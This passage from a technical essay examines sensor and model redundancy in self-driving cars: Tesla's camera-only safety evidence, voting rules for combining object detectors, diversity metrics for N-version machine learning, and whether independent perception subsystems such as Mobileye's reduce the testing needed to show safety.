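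Tesla's main evidence concerns supervised driving. In *Testimony of Lars Moravy* (Moravy, 2026), Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering told a US Senate committee that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) travel 5.1 million miles on average before a major collision, compared with a national average of 699,000. A human driver watches the road throughout those miles, so the collision figures omit failures where the driver braked for something the cameras missed. Tesla considers the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most direct, but those cars are from the same fleet, so the comparison shows little about what a LIDAR would have added. The newer European figures that EVwire describes, from about 70,000 users in five countries, also come from supervised driving.

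Tesla's robotaxis provide a more relevant test, but a small one. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates the national average at one minor collision every 229,000 miles, which would mean three or four crashes in 800,000 miles. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the two figures may not count the same kinds of crash. The total also does not show how many of the crashes were related to sensing.

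*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's supervised system. The investigators were concerned that the system fails to detect when glare or airborne material such as dust has degraded its cameras, or warns the driver too late. They also found further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

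Tesla has updated the software that detects degraded cameras, and its analysis suggests that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. Tesla also says that a new way of processing camera signals, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the glare problem. NHTSA had no information on when Tesla introduced the update or which cars had it, and moved the case to a more detailed engineering analysis. The nine incidents show one condition degrading the only type of sensor that the system uses, but they cannot establish a failure rate among an estimated 2.4 million cars, especially since NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

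Musk has acknowledged a related limit. When Tesla extended its Austin robotaxi hours from 10 pm to 11 pm in October 2026, he said that the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Shorter hours are a legitimate safety measure, but in the terms of Littlewood and colleagues' model, they make dark roads a rarer demand without making them less difficult, so they give no protection when the cars do drive in the dark. This limit matters more as Tesla removes human supervision. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists six metropolitan areas where the company is expanding unsupervised service. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in September with cars that have no brake pedal or steering wheel.

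Waymo has far more driverless experience, with over 200 million miles by August 2026. Thirumalai says these miles clearly support using several sensor types. The miles are good evidence that a car with cameras, LIDAR and radar can drive without a human on a large scale. But Waymo's cars had all three, so the miles do not show how the same software would have done with cameras alone. The companies also differ in their maps, software and choice of roads. Thirumalai also told Fortune (2025) that nobody can compare Waymo's system statistically with another because comparable safety metrics do not exist.

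A more direct test would use recorded drives from cars with all three sensors. Researchers could train one detector for each sensor type, label the objects using the combined data, and count how often the detectors miss the same object by day, at night and in fog. These counts would give an estimate of the covariance. Neither company appears to have published such a count.

Some failures would probably remain with any set of sensors. Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, writes that neither camera-only cars nor cars with sensor fusion reliably recognise unusual situations. A LIDAR can measure the exact shape of a fallen power line or an overturned trailer, but the car still needs software that responds correctly.

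## Combining the outputs and comparing both kinds in a simulator

A car with two detectors receives two lists of objects but can carry out only one action, so the benefit of using different detectors depends on the voter that combines their outputs.

### Comparing outputs by meaning

A lockstep comparison treats even a one-bit difference between two results as a fault. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* points out that this does not suit tasks such as object detection, where slightly different outputs can all be correct. For example, one detector may draw a box around a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.91, while another draws it three pixels further left with a confidence of 0.84. Differences like these would make a bitwise comparison raise an alarm on nearly every frame.

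The paper proposes semantic comparison instead, which checks whether the outputs mean the same thing, for example whether each confidence is above a threshold. Developers can get two or three outputs by running the function on copies of the input with slight alterations, such as a little added noise. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's software tool *Safexplain DIVRED* does this for images.

With object detectors, the voter must first work out which boxes refer to the same object. Casado-García and Heras, in *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, group boxes that have the same class and overlap enough. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU):

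IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers

Two boxes belong together if their IoU is above 0.5. Two boxes that are each 100 pixels wide and offset sideways by 20 pixels have an IoU of 80/120, or 0.67, so they match. At an offset of 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 60/140, or 0.43, and they no longer match. For a distant pedestrian only 10 pixels wide, an offset of four pixels is enough to prevent a match. The voter then treats two correct detections as two separate people, each reported by only one detector, and a majority rule discards both.

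The same thing happens when two detectors disagree about an object's class. If one labels a cyclist "person" and the other "bicycle", neither label has a majority, although either would be a good reason to brake.

### Three merging rules and one frame

Casado-García and Heras define three rules for deciding which groups to keep. The affirmative rule keeps a group if at least one detector reported it. The consensus rule requires more than half of the detectors, and the unanimous rule requires all of them. The voter then removes duplicate boxes within each group.

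Suppose detectors A, B and C process a frame that contains a car, a cyclist and a child stepping out from between parked vans. A and C misclassify a figure on a poster as a pedestrian, and B misclassifies a shadow as one.

| Object | Reported by | Affirmative | Consensus | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (real) | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyclist (real) | A, B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Child (real) | C | Yes | No | No |
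| Figure on a poster (false) | A, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shadow (false) | B | Yes | No | No |
| **Missed objects** | | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **False objects** | | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each rule makes two errors, but the errors have different effects on braking. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate the stopping distance in metres as

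distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 48.3 km/h (30 mph) with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 25.8 metres on dry asphalt and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt.

If the child is 30 metres ahead on a dry road, a car with the affirmative rule stops about four metres short. With the consensus rule, the car does not react until a second detector reports the child. If that takes half a second, the car travels another 6.7 metres before braking and hits the child at about 22 km/h.

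The affirmative rule also makes the car brake for the shadow, which Vassilev and colleagues call phantom braking. A driver behind who takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of at least 13.4 metres to avoid a collision. Fu and colleagues think false detections may be less severe than missed ones. That seems right for a single event, but a car that brakes for shadows every few minutes would be dangerous and unusable.

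Casado-García and Heras say the best rule depends on the detectors. Consensus generally gives a better balance, but the affirmative rule may work best when the detectors seldom report false objects and miss many real ones.

### Votes that use confidence

A voter can also use the detectors' confidence. Vassilev and colleagues average the confidence of several models that look for a stop sign, counting any confidence below 0.20 as zero. They consider the situation safe only if the average reaches a chosen threshold while the sign is still beyond the car's stopping distance. This method accounts for the time the car has left to stop, but averaging, like a majority vote, can hide a correct detection by a single model. If one of five models reports the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the others report nothing, the average is only 0.18.

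*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) compares voting methods for networks that classify traffic signs. Under majority voting, if three networks read a speed-limit sign as 20, 60 and 70, there is no output because none of the readings has a majority. Soft voting adds up the probabilities that the networks give each class and chooses the class with the highest total. Suppose the sign is a 20. Two networks each give 70 a probability of 0.55 and 20 a probability of 0.45, while the third gives them 0.05 and 0.95. Majority voting chooses 70, but soft voting chooses 20 because the probabilities add up to 1.85 for 20 and 1.15 for 70.

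Soft voting would fail in the same way if the third network were confidently wrong. Gao and colleagues prefer a method that also weights each network by how dangerous its typical mistakes are. Reading a 20 limit as 70 counts heavily, while confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing counts little, because the car should be careful at both. In their tests with three networks, this weighted soft voting improved accuracy and reduced severe misreadings. However, it gives each network a single weight for all classes, so a network that is generally safe keeps the same weight even on the signs it reads badly.

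### Two components and no tie-breaker

When two components disagree, there is no majority to decide between them, as with the golf cart's two distance sensors. In a study of handwritten digits that Machida (2025) describes, the system gives an output only when both networks agree. The networks could receive the original image or a noisy copy, and reliability ranged from about 0.992 to 0.997 depending on the combination.

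This measure of reliability, like the one in Wen and colleagues' traffic-sign model, does not count withheld answers as errors. But a moving car still has to do something when it has no answer.

The designer therefore has to choose what the car does when its components disagree. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier two-channel design in which the car may drive only through space that both channels report as free. Requiring a unanimous vote for free space amounts to an affirmative rule for obstacles, because either channel alone can stop the car. However, the car also reacts to false obstacles from either channel. If each channel reports one false obstacle an hour and they seldom coincide, the car brakes unnecessarily almost twice an hour.

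Slowing down when the outputs disagree is a compromise between carrying on and stopping. A car that slows from 48 to 30 km/h on a dry road cuts its stopping distance from 25.8 to 13.1 metres, according to Vassilev and colleagues' formula. It then has more time to resolve the disagreement with another frame, and a false alarm causes less disruption than if the car had stopped completely.

### Switching between complete driving channels

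Some cars have several channels, each of which turns sensor data into a planned path. Voting on paths works even less well than voting on boxes. If one channel plans to pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, both plans may be safe although they disagree, and their average leads into the obstacle.

Fu and colleagues propose Daruma, a design that selects one channel and can switch to another while the car is driving. It checks every channel's planned path against every channel's picture of the road, so three channels give nine estimates of risk. The system combines these with ordinary fault checks into a safety score for each channel, and an arbiter uses the scores to select which channel controls the car.

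For example, suppose only channel A detects a child ahead and plans to stop, while B and C plan to continue. Stopping is safe in all three channels' pictures of the road, at least if nobody is close behind. Continuing is safe in B's and C's pictures but leads to a collision in A's.

| | Picture from A (child) | Picture from B (clear) | Picture from C (clear) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's plan: stop | Safe | Safe | Safe |
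| B's plan: continue | Collision | Safe | Safe |
| C's plan: continue | Collision | Safe | Safe |

If the arbiter judges each plan by its worst result, it selects A's plan and stops the car, whereas a majority vote would have kept the car moving. It would do the same if A had detected a child who was not there. Daruma's designers therefore still have to choose between risking missed objects and risking false ones, and they do so when they decide how to turn nine risks into three scores.

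The arbiter does not always have to act immediately. One method that Fu and colleagues discuss calculates the last moment at which a switch or an evasive manoeuvre could still prevent a collision. Waiting until then gives a channel time to correct a brief error, so the car avoids some unnecessary interventions. But this calculation relies on the same pictures of the road, so if no channel has detected the child, the method cannot calculate when the car must act to avoid hitting the child.

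Fu and colleagues ran three driving systems, Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, in a simulator to test the idea that different channels fail at different times. They counted 42 errors. Apollo missed 2 objects, Autoware.Auto missed 4 and openpilot missed 17. Apollo was generally the most capable of the three, but in one run it detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto detected the cyclist earlier, and switching to it at that point could have helped.

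The experiment did not test such a switch. A script drove the car, and the researchers ran the three systems one after another on the same scenes, all in clear weather at a single crossroads. The results show that a better channel sometimes exists, but they do not show that an arbiter would identify it in time. An arbiter that switched from Apollo to openpilot at the wrong moment could make the car less safe.

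### Measuring how much a voter could gain

It would help to know how good a set of components is before choosing a voter. Machida's 2019 paper, *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, distinguishes two sources of diversity. Model diversity comes from using different models for the same task, which roughly corresponds to N-version design. Input diversity comes from different samples of the same scene, such as images from two camera angles. Input diversity is narrower than functional-level diversity because it does not require another type of sensor or another function.

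Machida describes each source with one number. For model diversity, α is the number of inputs that both models get wrong, divided by the number that the better model gets wrong. For input diversity, β is the probability that a model is wrong on the second input, given that it was wrong on the first. Lower values are better. If each model is wrong with probability f, then

P(two models both wrong on one input) = α × f

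P(one model wrong on both inputs) = β × f

Machida's numerical examples use f = 0.2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4. With these values, the first probability is 10% and the second is 8%. Giving each of the two models its own input reduces the probability to 5.5%, which is still above the 4% that independence would give.

These figures assume that the system succeeds whenever at least one answer is right, so they describe an ideal voter. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, introduced two measures that make the gap between the best and worst cases visible:

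Cov = 1 − (inputs that all versions get wrong) / (all inputs)

Cer = 1 − (inputs that at least one version gets wrong) / (all inputs)

Coverage (Cov) is the share of inputs on which at least one version is right, and certainty (Cer) is the share on which all versions are right. Adding a version cannot lower Cov or raise Cer.

Machida trained three kinds of classifier on handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000 images. The best, a neural network, made 109 errors, and the other two made 293 and 296. All three were wrong on only 66 images, so Cov was 0.9934, compared with 0.9891 for the network alone. At least one was wrong on 439 images, so Cer was 0.9561.

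A majority vote nevertheless did worse than the network alone, with a reliability of 0.9807, or 193 errors. By Machida's counts, the two weaker classifiers corrected the network on 20 images but outvoted it on 104 that it had classified correctly. If the three had failed independently, the vote would have made only about 15 errors.

The weaker classifiers were only part of the problem. Machida also combined three neural networks, which made 89, 109 and 155 errors individually. The counts imply that a majority vote would have made 90 errors, one more than the best network. All three networks were wrong on only 29 images, so a better way of combining their outputs could have avoided many of those errors.

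Machida's experiments are also a rough test of running one network on altered images. A network made 130 errors on 2,520 photographs of Belgian traffic signs. When it was run again with added noise, it corrected only three of those errors, and none of the three on stop signs. With shifted and rotated copies added as well, there were still three stop signs that the network misread in every copy, and the number it read correctly in every copy fell to 13 out of 45. Other kinds or amounts of noise might work better, but altering the input can evidently cause many disagreements without correcting a dangerous error.

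### Counting objects instead of images

Cov and Cer work poorly for street scenes, because one missed object makes the whole image count as wrong. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, therefore define versions that count objects:

Cov_OD = 1 − average of (errors that all versions share / all objects)

Cer_OD = 1 − average of (errors that at least one version makes / all objects)

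The averages run over all images. An error is either a missed object or a false detection. "All objects" means every real object in the image plus every false detection by any version.

The frame with the child contains five objects, three real and two false. The three detectors share no error, because C found the child, A and B found the cyclist, and neither false object appeared in every list. Cov_OD is therefore 1. Only the car was free of errors, so Cer_OD is 1/5, or 0.2.

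Nagao and Machida show that any voting rule must give a result between these values:

Cer_OD ≤ reliability ≤ Cov_OD

The upper limit holds because a voter that selects from the detectors' outputs cannot recover an object that every detector missed. The lower limit holds because no reasonable vote discards a correct detection that all of them share. In the example frame, each of the three merging rules handles three of the five objects correctly, a reliability of 0.6. The measure gives a missed child and a falsely detected shadow equal weight, so a designer cannot use it to determine which rule is safest.

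### Five cameras and five models in CARLA

Nagao and Machida tested both sources of diversity in one town in the CARLA driving simulator. For input diversity, they fitted a car with five forward-facing cameras, took 2,000 images with each and ran the detector YOLOv8n on all of them. For model diversity, they ran up to five detectors on the central camera's images, starting with YOLOv8n and adding RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD in that order.

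They also measured mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for object detectors. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off over all thresholds for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over all classes. A perfect detector scores 1. mAP does not measure reliability, so it need not fall between Cer_OD and Cov_OD.

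| Versions | Cameras: Cov_OD | Cameras: consensus mAP | Models: Cov_OD | Models: consensus mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.436 | 0.904 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.402 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.394 | 0.950 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.374 | 0.956 | 0.559 |

Adding cameras and adding models both raised coverage. But every extra camera lowered the mAP under the consensus rule, and with five cameras the affirmative and unanimous rules also scored lower than one camera, with mAPs of 0.387 and 0.308. Adding models raised the consensus mAP, which peaked at 0.609 with four models.

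The consensus column for the models rises and falls partly because of how Nagao and Machida define the rule. They require at least half of the versions, whereas Casado-García and Heras require more than half. One detection is therefore enough with two models, two are enough with three or four, and three are needed with five. The peak at four models comes from this fairly lenient threshold as well as from the extra model. The fifth model, SSD, was also the weakest.

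The gain is smaller when measured against the best single detector, RetinaNet, which scored 0.588. The four-model system improved on that by only 0.021 while running three more networks, and the five-model system scored lower than RetinaNet. A developer who started with YOLOv8n would have got most of the four-model system's benefit by switching to RetinaNet.

### Why the cameras did so badly

The camera results do not show that a second viewpoint is harmful. Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects' boxes in the central camera's image, and they do not describe moving the boxes from the other cameras to match. The outer cameras are 0.3 or 0.6 metres from the centre, so the same person appears at a different place in their images.

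For parallel cameras, this shift relative to an object's width does not depend on how far away the object is. A pedestrian half a metre wide shifts by 60% of their own width when the camera moves 0.3 metres. A perfect box from that camera would have an IoU of 0.25 with the central camera's box, so it would count as a false detection and the pedestrian would count as missed. A car 1.8 metres wide would still match at 0.3 metres, with an IoU of 0.71, but at 0.6 metres its IoU would be right at the threshold of 0.5.

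The individual cameras' scores fit this explanation. YOLOv8n scored 0.522 with the central camera, about 0.39 with the two next to it, and between 0.21 and 0.24 with the two outermost. Nagao and Machida attribute the decline to objects that are displaced or hidden in the offset views. A real car would correct for the displacement before combining the images.

Even with that correction, five similar cameras within 1.2 metres of one another would be a weak test of functional-level diversity, and the study includes no LIDAR or radar. The models are also an incomplete test of N-version design, because Nagao and Machida did not vary training data or teams as separate factors. Their experiment compares several nearby cameras with several existing models, and it tests only the models fairly.

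### How false detections can raise coverage

Cov_OD also has a weakness that affects both halves of the experiment. Its denominator includes every version's own false detections. Suppose an image contains ten real objects and the first detector finds eight of them, with no false detections. Its Cov_OD is 0.8. Now add a second detector that finds none of the ten objects and reports five that do not exist. The two detectors share two errors, but the total number of objects has grown to fifteen:

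Cov_OD = 1 − 2/15 = 0.87

Coverage has risen even though the second detector is useless, so the increase does not show that the system finds more pedestrians. In principle, a perfect voter could ignore that detector, and the false objects would then do no harm.

This displacement probably inflates the camera results. A correct detection with a displaced box counts as a new false detection, which enlarges the denominator. Displacement can also hide shared errors. If all five cameras mistake the same shadow for a person, their boxes appear in different places and may count as separate mistakes.

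The original Cov is a partial check because it divides by the number of images, which does not grow. It rose from 0.689 to 0.742 with five cameras and to 0.771 with five models, so some of the gain in coverage is real. By Cov, however, the uncovered share fell by 17% with cameras and 26% with models, compared with 50% and 77% by Cov_OD. Cov probably understates the gain, since it is much stricter and requires one version to get the entire image right. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

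A clearer measure would be the share of real objects that at least one version finds, with false detections counted separately. Nagao and Machida have published their images and detection results, so other researchers could calculate it.

### Which models cover each other's errors

Nagao and Machida then added two more YOLO models and tested all 21 pairs and 35 groups of three from the seven detectors. They conclude that models with different architectures cover more errors than similar ones. The three pairs of YOLO models had a Cov_OD of 0.845 to 0.855, while the best pair, FCOS and SSD, reached 0.929.

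Yet the pair with the lowest score, 0.842, was SSD and YOLOv5n, which have different architectures. The other two pairs of SSD with a YOLO model did about as badly as the pairs of two YOLO models. This may be because these detectors miss the same difficult objects whatever their design, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

Which models a pair contains explains the results better than the difference in their architectures does. All eleven pairs that include FCOS or RT-DETR have a Cov_OD above 0.904, and none of the other ten pairs exceeds 0.901. These two models may find objects that the others miss, or they may produce more false detections of their own, which would also raise Cov_OD.

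High coverage did not guarantee a good result either. FCOS and SSD together had an mAP of 0.551 under the affirmative rule, while FCOS alone scored 0.570. Across the groups of three, Cov_OD and mAP tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.72 under the affirmative rule and 0.61 under consensus. But the 35 groups reuse the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 35 separate systems would.

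Nagao and Machida recommend choosing as a third model the one with the lowest Cer_OD when paired with each of the existing two. Starting from FCOS and SSD, they choose RT-DETR, which raises Cov_OD the most, to 0.947. But YOLOv5n has a lower Cer_OD with FCOS than RT-DETR does (0.707 compared with 0.712), so the rule favours RT-DETR only if a developer averages the two values. The rule can also rank the alternatives wrongly. YOLOv5n has a lower Cer_OD than YOLOv11n with both existing models, but it raises Cov_OD only to 0.937, compared with 0.941 for YOLOv11n. A model can have a low Cer_OD because it finds different objects or because it makes more mistakes.

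## Whether redundancy reduces the testing needed

Nagao and Machida could compare seven detectors on 2,000 images because the detectors made plenty of mistakes. A driverless car should make dangerous mistakes so rarely that its developers could drive it for years without seeing one, which makes it very hard to prove that the car is safe enough. Redundancy might make this easier, because if two parts fail independently, developers could test each against a modest target and calculate how rarely both would fail together.

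### Mobileye's two subsystems

Mobileye designs its driverless cars around this argument. Its *True Redundancy* describes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and LIDAR. Each has to detect everything relevant around the car and build its own complete model of the surroundings. Mobileye has built development cars that drive on either subsystem alone.

According to Mobileye, most other companies combine the data from all sensors before building a single model, so they can test only the combined system and would need hundreds of millions of hours of data for each software update. Mobileye says that tens of thousands of hours are enough for its own subsystems. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) gives a figure of only "millions" of hours for the combined system, so the claimed reduction varies.

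In its safety methodology, Mobileye says that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities that each subsystem misses it. The company can therefore reduce testing by holding each subsystem to a much lower target for the mean time between failures. It counts an error as a perception failure only if the error inevitably leads to a crash.

Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iOS phone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same time. Phones with different software will seldom crash together, but a shared physical cause, such as falling into water, can still disable both.

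### The arithmetic of separate tests

Suppose each subsystem fails once in 30,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

1/30,000 × 1/30,000 = 1/900,000,000

or once in 900 million hours.

To test such a claim, developers can drive for a fixed time and require that no failure occurs. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the formula that ISO 21448 uses for this:

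T = −ln(α) / r

Here T is the length of the test, r is the highest acceptable failure rate and α is the chance that a system with exactly that rate passes by luck. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the test must last about three times the target interval between failures. If a failure occurs, the developers cannot simply extend the test, because that would give a bad system another chance to pass.

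| | Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 cars driving 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subsystem | One failure in 30,000 hours | 90,000 | Nearly 4 months |
| Whole system | One failure in 900 million hours | 2.7 billion | More than 9,000 years |

Developers who want 95% confidence in both subsystems at once need about 111,000 hours of testing for each, because either test could pass by luck. Even so, if the failures are independent, Mobileye is right that testing the subsystems separately takes far less driving than testing them together.

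Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give an earlier version of the argument, with three subsystems and a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. They do not require full independence. They assume that any two subsystems fail together at most c times as often as the product rule predicts, and show that

P(dangerous error) ≤ 6cp²

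where p is the highest probability that a subsystem misses a danger, or reports one that does not exist. For a target of one error in a billion, they estimate that developers need about 100,000 examples instead of a billion. That estimate holds only if c is small. If c were 300, each subsystem would need about 17 times as much data.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect c to be small because the sensors have different weaknesses, but they do not measure it. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, which seldom confuse a camera. They expect fog to make cameras miss objects and to make LIDAR report objects that are not there. This difference seems plausible in some weather, but dense fog can also hide real objects from a LIDAR.

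The argument is also weaker with two subsystems than with three. A majority vote among three protects against both missed objects and false detections. With two, the product rule applies to missed objects only if either subsystem alone can make the car brake, and then their false alarms add up, as in the two-channel design that Fu and colleagues describe. Testing the subsystems separately therefore doesn't reduce the testing needed for false alarms.

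Weast (2020), then a vice president at Mobileye, argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* that false detections make the ride uncomfortable but cause no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Many drivers follow more closely than that. Betschinske and colleagues describe an example in ISO 21448 that treats unintended emergency braking as a hazard because it can cause a rear-end collision that is neither generally controllable nor harmless.

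### How long a failure lasts

Multiplying two hourly failure rates treats two failures as coincident if they happen in the same hour. The figure of 900 million hours relies on this assumption. So does a similar calculation by Weast, in which two subsystems that each fail once in 10,000 hours fail together once in 100 million hours. Weast describes them as failing "at exactly the same time" but does not state the one-hour window.

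If failures are brief, an hour is far too long a period for counting two failures as coinciding. If the car meets 1,000 relevant objects an hour, as in the earlier example with three detectors, a subsystem that fails once in 30,000 hours misses one object in 30 million. If the misses are independent, both subsystems miss the same object only once in 900 billion hours, a thousandth of the rate that the hourly calculation gives.

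Other failures last much longer than an hour. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a calibration fault can shift measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy. Suppose every failure of the radar-LIDAR subsystem is of this kind and goes unnoticed for 100 hours. The camera subsystem has a one in 300 chance of failing during that time, so the car would lose both about once in nine million hours. That is a hundred times the rate given by the hourly calculation, even though the two failures are independent.

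### When 1% of failures coincide

The result is even more sensitive to shared causes. If 1% of one subsystem's failures coincide with a failure of the other, perhaps in dense fog or when slush covers the front of the car, both fail together once in 3 million hours, which is 300 times as often as if their failures were independent.

| Share of one subsystem's failures that coincide | Both fail once in | Compared with independence |
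|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30,000 (independent) | 900 million hours | The same |
| 0.1% | 30 million hours | 30 times as often |
| 1% | 3 million hours | 300 times as often |
| 10% | 300,000 hours | 3,000 times as often |

A share of 1% is not especially pessimistic. In the made-up example of a camera and a LIDAR that both struggled in bad weather, positive covariance meant that about 4% of each sensor's failures coincided with a failure of the other.

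Making the subsystems more reliable may also help less than the product rule suggests. Halving both failure rates makes joint failures four times rarer if failures are independent, but only twice as rare if 1% of failures still coincide. In the second case, each subsystem would have to fail no more than once in nine million hours to reach the original target of one joint failure in 900 million hours, and testing that would take 27 million hours.

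Coincident failures could even make up a larger share of the remaining failures as the subsystems improve. Developers can fix many ordinary errors by collecting more data, but the subsystems may still miss a pedestrian whom fog hides from every sensor.

### Showing that few failures coincide

The separate tests cannot measure how many failures coincide, because a subsystem that passes its 90,000-hour test has no failures to compare with the other subsystem's record.

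The comparison is even harder when the subsystems are tested in separate cars. In 2020, Mobileye was running one development fleet with only cameras and another with only radar and LIDAR. Data from cars on different trips cannot show whether both subsystems would have missed the same pedestrian. Intel's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite* describes later prototypes, Mobileye's first to combine the two subsystems in one vehicle. Such cars can record coincident failures, but developers still have to wait for failures to happen.

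Suppose the developers collect failures of the camera subsystem and check whether the radar-LIDAR subsystem failed at the same time. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 30,000 coincide, they would need about 90,000 camera failures without a single coincidence. Since the cameras fail once in 30,000 hours, this would take

90,000 × 30,000 = 2.7 billion hours

This is exactly as long as testing the whole system directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach essentially the same result for the correlation between two subsystems' failures. They calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as a direct test, even if the true correlation is zero.

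They also estimate how many labelled images a direct test would need. They start from the rate of fatal accidents in Germany in 2019 and require automated cars to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers. On their most favourable assumptions, developers would need 1.5 trillion images. Labelling these would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product that year.

| Subsystems | Images needed if failures are independent | Images needed with a correlation of 0.01 |
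|---|---|---|
| Two | 52 million | 37 billion |
| Three | 1.5 million | 5 billion |

For two subsystems, a correlation of 0.01 increases the number of test images needed by a factor of about 700, even though many researchers would call two quantities with such a low correlation unrelated.

### Five views of a handwritten digit

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured how far different inputs reduce the correlation. Training their pairs of networks on separate data had lowered it only to about 0.6. To imitate different sensors, they used 3D-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits stored as 3D point clouds. They chose five fixed angles at random, rotated every digit to each angle and flattened it into a 2D image. Each of five networks received one of these views.

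The table compares them with five networks that all received the same pictures of letters. The last row is calculated from the networks' individual accuracies.

| | Letters, same picture | Digits, five views |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each network | 91% | 70% to 82% |
| Average correlation of failures | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| All five wrong | 4% | 3% |
| All five wrong if independent | 0.0006% | 0.09% |

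The different views reduced the correlation far more than different training data had. The networks were individually much worse at the digits, but it was slightly more common for at least one of the five to be right. All five were still wrong at once about 30 times as often as they would have been if they had failed independently.

Training the five networks together with a penalty for shared errors lowered the average correlation to 0.15 at the strongest setting, but the accuracy of four of the networks then fell below 40%. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that, with the correlations they measured, redundancy would reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most. For two subsystems with a correlation of 0.24, the factor would be about four.

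These experiments support Littlewood and colleagues' warning that different inputs do not guarantee independent failures, but they cannot show how often a camera and a radar fail together. The correlation could be lower in a car, because a radar measures something that a camera does not record, whereas all five views in the experiments came from the same cloud of points. It could also be higher, because rain or slush can degrade a car's sensors all at once but cannot affect the five views of a digit.

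The digit networks also erred far more often, on roughly a fifth to a third of their inputs, whereas the argument about testing concerns subsystems that fail once in tens of thousands of hours. The correlation between common errors may be a poor guide to the correlation between rare ones. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results do not apply directly to cameras, LIDAR and radar.

### Partial credit for redundancy

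Mobileye's approach could save a lot of testing even without full independence. If 1% of each subsystem's failures coincide with a failure of the other, the combined system fails a hundredth as often as either subsystem. Testing the combined system directly to show a rate of one failure in 3 million hours would take 9 million hours. If the developers had good evidence that no more than 1% of failures coincide, they could support the same claim by testing each subsystem for 90,000 hours.

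BMW used a related approach for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method with a simplified example. A car has a camera, a LIDAR and a radar, and it brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the LIDAR misses once and the radar misses twice.

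Werling and colleagues do not take zero misses as proof that the first sensor never fails. They estimate each failure probability as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 0.000011. Testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the redundant design reduces the data a hundredfold.

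The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how easily a small test can overlook a shared cause. Suppose that something defeats two of the sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000. The system's failure probability would then be about ten times as high as the estimate, yet a test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case.

To account for shared causes, Werling and colleagues recommend training the sensor channels on independent datasets. When engineers can identify a common cause, they recommend splitting the test data by condition and estimating the failure probabilities separately for each. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so a model that treats these effects as unrelated may underestimate the risk. For unidentified causes, Werling and colleagues point to general models of dependent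 failures but acknowledge that the degree of dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures.

Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO 21448 also allows developers to set lower test targets for redundant channels, provided the channels have no shared failure modes. They consider the approach promising, but say that developers need detailed knowledge of the system's internals to avoid overlooking dependencies. They also doubt that it suits whole functions, saying that a fully independent second channel is usually neither affordable nor desirable for something as complex as automatic emergency braking. Mobileye, however, is trying to build one for the entire perception system.

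### Measuring an upper limit

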